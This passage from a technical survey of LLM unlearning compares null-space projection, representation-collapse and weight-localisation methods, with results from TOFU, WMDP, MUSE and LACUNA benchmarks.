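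The projection also limits how much updates can change the model's outputs on the forget set, and a higher threshold loosens that limit. In the example, no permitted update can change the layer's output for a forget input of (6, 3), which lies on the same line as the retained inputs. For a forget input of (3, 1), only 2 per cent of the squared length lies in the free direction. Whichever forget loss the engineer uses, permitted updates to a layer can't remove knowledge that the model represents there in the same directions as retained knowledge.

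Methods set the threshold in different ways. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which works on models that handle images and text, takes a fixed number of directions with the smallest eigenvalues. *KUDA* sets the forget loss to its most aggressive level, lowers the threshold until forgetting starts to weaken, and chooses a value slightly above that point. In one case forgetting weakened at 0.001, so *KUDA* used 0.002.

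On MUSE News, KUDA scored 53.1 on retained knowledge, compared with 55.0 for the original model, 40.7 for SimNPO and 39.0 for RMU. It also forgot far more than it should have, scoring 0.3 on the knowledge to be forgotten, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model.

### Null-space LoRA

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, build the projection into a low-rank adapter. Their method, NSRU, changes a frozen matrix by

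ΔW = s·B·A·N,

where s is a fixed scaling factor and N removes the protected directions. Because N is a fixed part of the adapter, ΔW gives zero on the protected directions whatever values B and A take, so Adam's rescaling can't break the guarantee.

NSRU trains on three losses at once. The first trains the model to answer each forget question with a safe reply that another language model wrote in advance. The second is gradient ascent on the original answer, and the third is ordinary training on the retain set.

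The method protects less than the formula suggests. Ju and colleagues take one vector from each retain example, at the last token of the prompt or text, and protect at most 128 directions per matrix. They choose enough directions to cover 90 per cent of the squared length captured by the top 128, not 90 per cent of the total squared length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model they used for TOFU, the attention matrices take 4,096 inputs, so at least 97 per cent of directions can still change.

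These are the results on Forget05:

| Method | Extraction strength, forget set | Word overlap, retain set | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| NPO | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.096 | 0.088 |
| TRU (also trains on target replies) | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.485 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
| NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NSRU without projection | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.612 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
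| NSRU without retain loss | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.000 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ |

The projection produced a clear but modest gain of 0.074 in utility. Removing the retain loss while keeping the projection reduced utility to zero, so the retain loss provides most of the protection. The retain loss also explains how NSRU could end with higher utility than the original model. NSRU's forget quality is far below 0.05, as expected for a model trained to give a set reply that a retrained model would never give.

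On WMDP, NSRU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.6 to 27.3 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7 to 56.5. On benign MMLU subjects close to biosecurity, accuracy fell from 64.9 to 63.9. With each of the five rival methods, the model lost most of its MMLU accuracy above guessing. RMU left MMLU accuracy at 23.0 per cent, but Li and colleagues had found that its first version preserved nearly all of the same model's MMLU accuracy at a similar level of forgetting. NSRU is therefore about as good as a well-tuned RMU, despite the gap of more than 30 points in this comparison. Ju and colleagues also tried translated questions and jailbreak prompts, with which biosecurity accuracy reached at most 26.6 per cent, but these tests changed only the prompt, not the weights.

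### UUE

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces UUE, which computes most of its update in a single calculation instead of many gradient steps. It places a square matrix U after the MLP in several middle layers, so that the MLP's output h becomes Uh. U starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The method then works as follows:

1. Collect the MLP outputs on the retain set, form their Gram matrix, and build N from the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below γ.
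2. For each token of the forget set, use gradient descent to find a small addition to h that makes the original answer more likely. Call the result a.
3. Find the change E to U that brings the new output as close as possible to −a, with a penalty on the size of E and the condition that E acts only on the free directions.

Step 3 minimises a sum of squares, so it has one exact solution and cannot diverge as gradient ascent can. A variant, UUE-L, uses a low-rank E and finds it by gradient descent.

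With the small model Phi-1.5 on Forget01, UUE reached a forget quality of 0.054, just above the usual threshold, while utility went from 0.521 to 0.520. With Llama-2-7B, forget quality was 0.027, below the threshold. On Forget05, UUE fell far short of the threshold with both models, though it damaged Llama-2-7B much less than NPO did. Word overlap was 0.889 with UUE and 0.654 with NPO on the retain set, and 0.482 and 0.579 on the forget set. Several of UUE's replies about forgotten authors were incoherent.

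Tests with Phi-1.5 on Forget01 show how little the exact threshold mattered compared with the choice of layers:

| Setting | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.01, layers 10–15 | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| γ = 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.521 | 0.332 | 0.923 |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.315 | 0.908 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.029 | 0.458 | 0.392 | 0.672 |
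| Layers 18–23 | 0.006 | 0.517 | 0.655 | 0.920 |

Removing the projection clearly reduced utility and retained knowledge, and did not improve forgetting. Removing Wikipedia texts from the retain set made little difference until few were left. However, UUE compares a sum over all tokens with a fixed γ, so doubling the retain set roughly doubles every eigenvalue and leaves fewer free directions.

UUE's results on WMDP are weaker. Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy fell from 64.5 to 37.0 per cent, still well above guessing, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 60.8 to 48.7. The RMU baseline in the same experiments did worse on both, at 40.9 and 42.4. On Yi-34B, biosecurity accuracy was 45.2 per cent after UUE and 51.2 after RMU, but Li and colleagues had reduced it much further with the first version of RMU. The free directions may not contain enough of the hazardous knowledge, although other parts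 of the method could equally be responsible. As with any separate adapter, deleting U restores all the removed knowledge.

### How much room successive requests leave

When a model handles deletion requests one after another, there is more to protect each time. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) protect the inputs from earlier forget sets instead of those from retained text. They reason that a later update could restore a deleted fact, or push further on something the model has already forgotten and reduce its utility further without any benefit.

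Their method, continual orthogonal projection (COP), does not restrict updates for the first unlearning request. After each request, it collects every layer's inputs on the forget set, removes the parts that lie along directions already on a list of protected ones, and adds the strongest remaining directions to the list, up to a cap. It stores only these directions, not the deleted text. Later updates, including the retain loss's contribution, must give zero when applied to any direction on the list.

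The list never shrinks. If a layer has d inputs and the list holds k directions, later updates have d − k directions left. The main experiments cap each request at 256 directions, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could fill up after eight requests, and a ninth could not change it. A request can run out of usable directions sooner if its inputs resemble those of earlier requests. A lower cap delays this but leaves some of each earlier forget set unprotected.

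Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output on an earlier forget example stays exactly the same, for any step size, if all the example's layer inputs lie in the protected directions. The proof requires every trainable parameter to belong to a projected matrix, and the projection to apply to the final weight update. In their experiments, AdamW acts after the projection and some parameters train without projection, so the protection is approximate.

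They split TOFU's Forget05 into five requests of two authors each. These are the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama after the fifth, where the original model had a utility of 0.599 and an extraction strength of 0.73:

| Forget loss | Utility, plain | Utility, COP | Extraction strength, plain | Extraction strength, COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
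| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| "I don't know" | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

COP prevented the model from collapsing under the two losses that otherwise destroyed it, and helped moderately with the other two. ALKN had kept most of its utility in its own five-request test, but ended here with a utility of 0.004.

Protecting forgotten text preserves general utility surprisingly well. TOFU's forget and retain questions have the same form, so the protected directions probably cover much of what the retained questions use. Raising the cap from 16 to 256 increased utility with every loss and hardly affected extraction strength, which fits this explanation. On RWKU, where the targets were real people, COP raised SimNPO's final utility from 0.620 to 0.720 but NPO's only from 0.603 to 0.605. All the runs used one random seed, and none included a relearning test.

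Five requests are too few to show what happens when unused input directions run out. In *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) removed 30 classes in turn from an image classifier by changing a final layer with only 64 inputs. Each update had to avoid the input directions that earlier updates had used. The number of free directions fell steadily for about 15 requests and then levelled off. After all 30, accuracy on the retained classes was 58.1 per cent, close to the original 60.4, but accuracy on the supposedly forgotten classes was still 53.8 per cent. Merging ordinary adapters instead gave 12.7 per cent on the retained classes and 0.8 per cent on the forgotten ones. A shortage of free directions can't fully explain the failure to forget, because accuracy on the forgotten classes had already risen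 from 33.8 per cent after five requests to 48.4 after ten, when free directions still remained.

### Why damage falls on whole rows and columns

Null-space projection needs retained text to identify the directions to protect. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) look for these directions in the forget text instead. They argue that unlearning fails because most of an update targets general features that the forget text shares with other text.

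In one example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama unlearns "The capital of France is Paris". The disruption to another sentence is measured by the cosine between the updates for the two sentences, which predicts damage from a small step and does not directly count forgotten facts. By this measure, the update disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly as the target, but the German version of the Paris sentence only 54 per cent as strongly. The update therefore acts more on the form of the sentence than on the fact.

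The structure of the gradient explains where the damage occurs. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The entry in row i and column j is δᵢ·xⱼ, so a large xⱼ enlarges every entry in column j, and a large δᵢ enlarges every entry in row i.

A mask over single weights can miss many of the directions that retained text uses. Suppose a retained fact used to build the mask has x = (3, 0) and δ = (2, 0). Its gradient is nonzero only in the top left weight, so the mask freezes only that weight. Another retained fact with the same x but δ = (0, 2) depends on the bottom left weight, which the mask still allows to change. Freezing the whole first column protects both facts.

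Sondej and Yang tested this on one weight matrix. They used the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy to decide what to mask, then compared disruption of the Madrid fact with transfer to a reworded Paris fact. Transfer should be high. Disruption was 33 per cent of transfer when they masked single weights, and masking whole rows and columns reduced the ratio to 5 per cent. The improvement is large, but it comes from a single fact, and the method they later built doesn't mask rows and columns.

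### Collapse of irrelevant representations

The final method removes directions instead, because a single entry of x usually contributes to several features, some relevant and some not. It assumes that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to the particular fact. CIR trains only MLP matrices and works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model and store each matrix's inputs x and output gradients δ.
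2. Compute the average input and the 24 principal components of the inputs, which are the directions along which they vary most. Do the same for the output gradients, with 36 components.
3. On the next pass, subtract from each x and δ the parts along these common directions.
4. Form the weight update from what remains, as δxᵀ, and apply it.
5. Recompute the components after each pass, because they drift as the model changes.

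The input side of CIR uses the same algebra as null-space projection. After the common part of x is removed, the update has almost no effect on inputs that consist only of common directions. The two methods choose the directions differently, and CIR also filters the output side. CIR worked best when the components came from the forget set, and using 12 to 48 components worked about equally well.

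CIR accepts any forget loss, but lowering the score of the correct token stopped the model from recalling hazardous answers without stopping it from recognising them in multiple-choice questions. Sondej and Yang therefore use a loss that reduces the dot product between each MLP's current and original outputs until it reaches zero, and apply it in layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. An optional retain loss penalises changes to the model's internal vectors on related harmless text.

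### CIR's results on WMDP

The forget set consisted of three short sentences for each WMDP question. To test relearning, Sondej and Yang fine-tuned the unlearned model for 100 epochs on four fifths of the facts and measured its accuracy on the held-out fifth, roughly 20 to 35 questions per subject.

CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best baseline on biosecurity and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These multiples are large mainly because the baselines, GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, barely lowered it. Even without a retain loss, accuracy after the attack was 51 per cent on biosecurity and 41 per cent on cybersecurity with CIR, and results were better with the retain loss.

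Sondej and Yang measured damage as the rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text. They stopped CIR at a rise of 0.1 per cent but let the baselines continue to 3 per cent, to help them, because none had lowered accuracy by more than one point under the stricter limit. The claim that CIR disrupts the model 30 times less therefore largely reflects the limits they chose. The comparison still favours CIR, which lowered accuracy more with less damage, but it includes no other projection method and omits RMU and NPO.

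Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, test CIR more cleanly by running the same losses with and without it on Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and "MLP loss" is Sondej and Yang's dot-product loss. The original model scored 65.1 on MMLU, 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biosecurity.

| Method | Cyber: MMLU | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: relearned | Bio: MMLU | Bio: unlearned | Bio: relearned |
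|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| MLP loss | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP loss with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |

With both forget losses, CIR almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge while achieving similar or better forgetting. This is among the strongest evidence for any restricted update. CIR hardly slowed relearning when combined with RMU, but with the MLP loss it prevented most of the recovery on biosecurity and about half on cybersecurity.

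### Forgetting gained before a 0.1 per cent rise

Sondej and Yang also report that the retain loss can be used to predict which forgetting will last. In 50 unlearning runs on the cybersecurity questions, fine-tuning restored accuracy at most to its level when the retain loss had risen by 0.1 per cent. Forgetting after that point was usually reversible. Letting CIR continue until the loss had risen by 1 per cent hardly lowered accuracy after fine-tuning.

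Their explanation is that a rising retain loss is a sign of damage to general features. An attacker's training text also uses those features, so fine-tuning on that text repairs them even if the text contains none of the forgotten facts.

The rule needs testing elsewhere, because all 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one set of questions. Sondej and Yang also found the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, as the highest for which the pattern held. Xiao and colleagues' results fit the rule poorly. With CIR and the MLP loss, the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by only 0.1 per cent, yet cybersecurity accuracy recovered by 17 points. This doesn't directly contradict the rule, which refers to loss on the retain set rather than on Wikipedia, but it shows that a small rise in loss on general text doesn't guarantee that forgetting will last.

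Xiao and colleagues offer a related explanation for the remaining recovery. They found that unlearning mostly changes a model's internal vectors along the directions in which they already vary most, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of the change there. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes those directions from the vectors before computing the forget loss. Adding MCU to CIR and the MLP loss lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent on cybersecurity and from 29.7 to 26.4 per cent on biosecurity. Without CIR, MCU made little difference on either.

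They also tried removing the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, a control that most work on restricted updates lacks. Accuracy after relearning was 37.6 per cent on cybersecurity and 29.7 per cent on biosecurity, practically the same as with CIR alone. MCU's gain therefore depends on which directions it removes, not just how many.

CIR's central assumption suits isolated facts, but Sondej and Yang expect it to fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the features of these tendencies may be common in ordinary text. Removing the common directions would then also remove the target.

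## Does it matter whether the updated parameters are the ones that store the knowledge?

Many methods that freeze layers or mask weights assume that a model stores a fact in particular weights, and that unlearning works best when it changes only those weights. But even if a researcher finds exactly where a model stores a fact, changing those weights might work no better than changing others.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found such a gap in model editing. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly, such as the country a university is in. For each fact, they scored the MLPs at every layer by causal tracing, with noise added to the subject's name in the prompt. They then inserted a false answer at various layers using ROME, an editing method that changes the down matrix of a single MLP. If tracing shows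 where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with high scores.

Edits were not more successful where tracing scores were higher. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between a fact's tracing score and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and the tracing score explained 1.6 per cent. The effect of layer is probably due almost entirely to edits failing at the last layer. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every other layer, which left very little variation for tracing scores to explain.

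Hase and colleagues also tested four more editing tasks and three more editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. One of the tasks was fact erasure, which lowers the probability of the true answer and so amounts to unlearning one fact. Tracing was no more useful there than for inserting falsehoods. It helped most, though still very little, in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

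Hase and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a transformer accumulates an answer over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. They find this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. Their evidence covers short factual prompts and two fairly small models. It is a good reason not to use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, but it doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where facts are stored. The experiments measured only the edited models' answers, so they also don't show what happened to the original facts.

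### Random value vectors against chosen ones

Unlearning takes many gradient steps on many facts at once, so a result about single edits might not apply to it. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) ran the equivalent test on TOFU's Forget10 task. Its unit was the value vector, which is one hidden neuron's outgoing weights in an MLP's down matrix. An MLP's output is the sum of its value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, and earlier interpretability work suggests that these vectors hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

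Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors by three existing methods, Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE, and trained only the top 10 per cent with NPO. Activations ranks vectors higher when their neurons respond strongly to the forget text, while MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients from the forget and retain data. As a control, they trained a random 10 per cent of the vectors.

One run can look better than another just because it stopped earlier or later. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues blended each unlearned model with the original in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent, and plotted how much of the other knowledge remained at each level of forgetting. They measured both with extraction strength and used the area under the curve as one score. The other score is the logarithm of forget quality when model utility has dropped to 95 per cent of its starting value. Higher is better for both scores.

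| Value vectors trained | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Llama-3.1-8B: log forget quality | OLMo-2-7B: area | OLMo-2-7B: log forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Random vectors did best on every measure. On Llama, their lead over WAGLE in area is within the variation between random seeds, but on OLMo they lead the best alternative by 0.04, which is far outside that variation. Jia and colleagues had found that WAGLE kept more utility than a random mask on the same task, but they compared each method at a single stopping point.

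Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until each run had forgotten nearly everything. The rate had to be six times as high for random vectors as for those chosen by Activations or WAGLE, so the chosen vectors seem to have more influence over the forgotten answers. They may have just as much extra influence over the retained answers, which would explain why choosing them didn't improve the trade-off.

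None of the runs in this comparison forgot well. Even the best forget quality in the table is far below TOFU's usual threshold.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed two of the methods. WAGLE normally scores single weights, and MemFlex scores the modules of a low-rank adapter, but they rescored both by value vector so that every method selected from the same units. They then reran the original WAGLE on Llama, training the top 80 per cent of single weights. The area was 0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for a random 80 per cent, and the logarithms of forget quality were −13.5 and −11.4. This only partly answers the objection, because a random 80 per cent of the weights includes about four fifths of those that WAGLE selects. With 5 per cent of value vectors, or with RMU's loss in place of NPO, WAGLE's area was 0.005 higher than random selection's, but its forget quality was lower.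 Lee and colleagues did not rerun the original MemFlex.

### Unlearning where the knowledge was planted

Poor results for three ranking methods might only mean that all three looked in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the need to look, by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retained authors only. This is the ideal result of unlearning.
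2. They picked a random 10 per cent of the value vectors and trained the model on the forget authors, with every other weight frozen. Whatever the model learned about these authors had to come from changes to those vectors.
3. They ran unlearning on this model twice, once training only the planted vectors and once training an equal number of other vectors.

If location matters, the first of the two runs should forget more for the same loss of retained knowledge. These are the averages over five seeds for Llama, where WGA is a version of gradient ascent that gives less weight to tokens the model already finds unlikely, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer:

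| Forget loss | Area: planted vectors | Area: other vectors | Log forget quality: planted | Log forget quality: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | −10.0 | −10.3 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | −8.6 | −9.5 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | −13.6 | −13.3 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | −13.6 | −13.8 |

The planted vectors had no consistent advantage. In the 16 comparisons across two models, four losses and two scores, every p-value was above 0.3. A test on synthetic personal records gave areas of 0.482 and 0.473, with a p-value of 0.44.

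A high p-value means only that an experiment did not detect a difference, not that none exists. This hardly matters for the area scores, because the two averages never differed by more than 0.009. The forget-quality scores are much noisier. With NPO on Llama, the planted vectors scored almost ten times as high if the logarithms are in base 10, but five seeds were too few to distinguish this from chance.

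Lee and colleagues then considered whether the loss was the cause. Unlearning losses depend only on the model's output, so training with them might not take advantage of the right location even when updates are restricted to it. They replaced the loss with one that trained each MLP's output to match that of the ideal model from step 1. Training the other vectors could match those outputs about as closely as training the planted ones.

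Unlearning can correct a model's output without removing the stored fact. Suppose an MLP has two hidden neurons whose value vectors are single numbers, both equal to 1. A forget question activates the neurons at 2 and 1, so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Planting a fact raises the first value to 3 and the output to 7. Unlearning can bring the output back to 3 either by returning the first value to 1, which removes the fact, or by lowering the second value to −3, which cancels its effect. The output on that question is the same in both cases. But if different wording activates the neurons at 1 and 0, the output is 1 after the first change and 3 after the second, the same as when the planted fact was in place. After the second change, training that restored the second value to 1 would also bring the fact back.

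Lee and colleagues' evidence that location doesn't matter is limited to the balance between forgetting and retention in the model's answers. They ran no relearning test, so how easily the knowledge can be recovered may still depend on which weights were updated. Every run in the planted experiment was also restricted to 10 per cent of the value vectors, so the results bear on which weights to train but can't show whether restricting the update helps. Lee and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether the results apply to knowledge that a model learned with all its weights free to change.

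### LACUNA and its oracle

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted knowledge on a larger scale and did test whether it came back. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only their group's weights. With 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise the details well enough to be useful.

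Three groups form the forget set, so the planted weights make up 15 per cent of the available weights. For each of four details (email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence), the test uses 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The model had demonstrably learned all of these people's details.

The localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight ranks above a randomly chosen other weight, when all weights are ranked by how much unlearning changed them. A score of 0.5 is chance. Boglioni and colleagues also tried rankings based on whether the change reversed the planting, and reported the best score for each method. They compared SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, an editing method that uses null-space projection, with an oracle that runs GradDiff on the planted weights alone. The results for email addresses are as follows, with memorisation measured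 as the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicts correctly:

| Model and method | Localisation score | Forget set memorised | Retain set memorised | Change in ARC-Easy | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −6.0 | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −18.0 | −1.8 |
| 1B, oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | +2.0 | −1.2 |
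| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −20.0 | −28.8 |
| 7B, oracle | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The oracle's high localisation score is guaranteed, because the oracle can only change the planted weights. The other methods' low scores are more informative, although the test puts MemFlex at a disadvantage. The planted weights are scattered evenly through the model, so no choice of modules could contain many more of them than another.

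Low scores didn't prevent forgetting. MemFlex forgot as much as the oracle on the 7B model, and both MemFlex and SimNPO forgot more than the oracle on the 1B model's phone numbers. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result. The oracle's advantage is that it preserved more. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU accuracy by 28.8 points, and MemFlex did damage that doesn't show in the table. After MemFlex, the 7B model still ranked every correct token of the retained email addresses first, but the probability it gave to a complete answer averaged about zero, compared with 99.9 per cent after the oracle.

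To test relearning, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, then asked for each forgotten detail 200 times. They counted a person as leaked if the model gave the right answer even once. The oracle leaked the email addresses of the fewest people, followed by SimNPO, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked those of many. They conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust.

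Their other results are less clear. SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle for phone numbers and driver's licences, even though it changed the planted weights and the other weights almost equally. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model, although its localisation score was at chance. On that model, few email addresses leaked after oracle unlearning, and most of those also leaked after SimNPO, which suggests that some people's details were hard to unlearn whichever weights were updated. The attack was also mild, since it used none of the forgotten data.

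A bigger problem is that LACUNA doesn't test a random mask of the same size as the oracle's. The oracle differs from SimNPO in which weights it trains, how many it trains, its forget loss, and its balance between forgetting and retention. On the 1B model, SimNPO's forget loss had 300 times the weight of its retain loss, compared with 5 times for the oracle. The two forget losses are on different scales, so these ratios aren't directly comparable, but a weak retain term could account for some of SimNPO's damage. Isolating the effect of location would require running GradDiff on a random 15 per cent of the weights outside the planted set. Without that run, LACUNA shows that training only the right weights is enough for good unlearning, even with a loss as crude as GradDiff, but not that training other weights would have been worse.

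### Accurate localisation, poor prediction

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, report what looks like the most direct evidence against localisation. They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a low-rank adapter. A localisation score distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981 (0.5 is chance, as with LACUNA's score). They then used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts in both places, with about 6 million trainable parameters each time. Unlearning worked better in the place where the fact was stored for only 17 of the 36 facts.

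That rate is close to chance because the adapter did better on 35 of the 36 facts. The figures imply that 18 facts were stored in each place, so the storage location would match the better choice about half the time, whatever the effect of location. The experiment compares two types of update that differ in much more than location. It shows that the type of update can matter more than where a fact is stored, but it doesn't test whether, with one type of update, changing the weights that store a fact works better than changing others.

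### Choosing weights by the effect of the update

Qian and colleagues propose to stop looking for storage and instead predict what the update will do. Their Intervention Score rates groups of weights, which in the main experiments are again single neurons' outgoing weights. For each group, the engineer computes how a small unlearning step in that group alone would affect four things:

- F, the predicted gain in forgetting;
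- R, the predicted rise in the loss on retained data;
- Q, the predicted rise in the loss on other behaviour that needs protecting;
- N, the predicted change on neutral text.

The score is

(F − max(R, Q, 0)) / (|N| + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The engineer trains the groups with the highest scores, up to a fixed number of weights.

Suppose the first two weights in the earlier four-weight example, without Q, form one group and the last two form another. A step in the first group gives 25 units of forgetting and 5 of damage. A step in the second gives 5 units of forgetting and lowers the retain loss, which the score counts as zero damage. If both groups disturb neutral text equally, the first scores higher, 20 to 5, but if the first disturbs it ten times as much as the second, the second scores higher.

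Because the score depends on the forget loss, changing the loss changes which weights are selected. On TOFU, the sets chosen for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard similarity of 0.143, so they shared about a quarter of their groups. The score uses the gradient before the optimiser rescales it, so it has the same weakness under Adam as the projection methods.

The best weights to train may also change during the run, so Qian and colleagues added a revision step. On TOFU, training pauses at step 160 of 200. The engineer swaps the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of the selected groups of weights for the best unselected ones, then trains with and without the swap for 20 steps and compares the results. If the swap helps enough, the engineer runs five versions to the end, each replacing between 0 and 10 per cent of the groups, and keeps the best.

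Revision raised the score on TOFU by an average of only 0.002 for NPO and 0.005 for SimNPO, while the gap between selection methods reached 0.298. Revision could hardly have lowered the score, since Qian and colleagues chose among the candidate sets by the same final score they report, and the unrevised set was always a candidate.

Their comparison of selection methods is more useful because it includes random selection with the same number of trainable weights. The final score is forgetting minus damage. For TOFU, the table shows how far each method scored below Intervention Score with revision, so lower is better. For LACUNA's 7B model, it shows the score itself, so higher is better. FILA here means selecting weights by FILA's ratio of forget to retain importance, and Projected Causal adapts earlier methods based on causal effects.

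| Selection method | TOFU, NPO: shortfall | TOFU, SimNPO: shortfall | LACUNA, NPO: score | LACUNA, SimNPO: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.005 | 0.007 | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| Storage score | 0.033 | 0.162 | 5.84 | 1.49 |
| WAGLE | 0.136 | 0.298 | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 0.095 | 0.210 | 6.37 | 1.75 |
| GRAIL | 0.002 | 0.001 | 5.61 | 1.58 |
| FILA | 0.003 | −0.001 | 5.36 | 1.61 |
| Projected Causal | 0.111 | 0.132 | 6.54 | 1.33 |

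On TOFU, random selection came close to the best methods and clearly beat WAGLE and MemFlex, as it had in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On LACUNA, it ranked ninth of ten methods with NPO and last with SimNPO. The choice of weights can therefore matter, but a method that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on the other. Changing only the loss also changes the rankings. On LACUNA, Projected Causal ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO.

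Random selection did poorly on LACUNA, where the location of the knowledge is known, but this is weak evidence that storage matters. Every neuron outside the last two layers has about the same share of planted weights, so no method could gain an advantage by finding neurons with many more of them. The better methods may have found the neurons whose weights changed most during planting, or simply those with the most influence on the answers. Qian and colleagues didn't include LACUNA's true mask in the comparison.

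With GradDiff, Intervention Score had no clear lead. Across LACUNA's four types of detail, its average with revision was 102.6, behind five of the eight other methods, and Projected Causal led with 109.7. Most of the gap came from birth cities. Without them, Intervention Score came first by 0.014, but Projected Causal moved ahead by 0.86 when Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with new seeds. They fairly describe the ranking as sensitive to the seed and don't claim that their method is best overall. The GradDiff comparison had no random control.

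### When very few weights may change

A random 10 per cent of value vectors may do well because it is large enough to contain some useful ones. The choice should matter more when the share is smaller. LOCUS is a useful case because it trains very few weights, all in components it selects by their causal effect.

Das and Roy varied the share of weights that LOCUS could change in Qwen3-8B. When it could change 0.1 per cent, accuracy on WMDP fell from 62.1 to 53.7 per cent. At 1 per cent, accuracy fell to 41.2 per cent and the model kept 96.1 per cent of its utility. At 5 per cent, accuracy fell to 38.8 per cent and utility to 91.8 per cent. Changing 1 per cent of the weights was therefore enough for most of the forgetting, though these figures don't show how a random set of the same size would have done.

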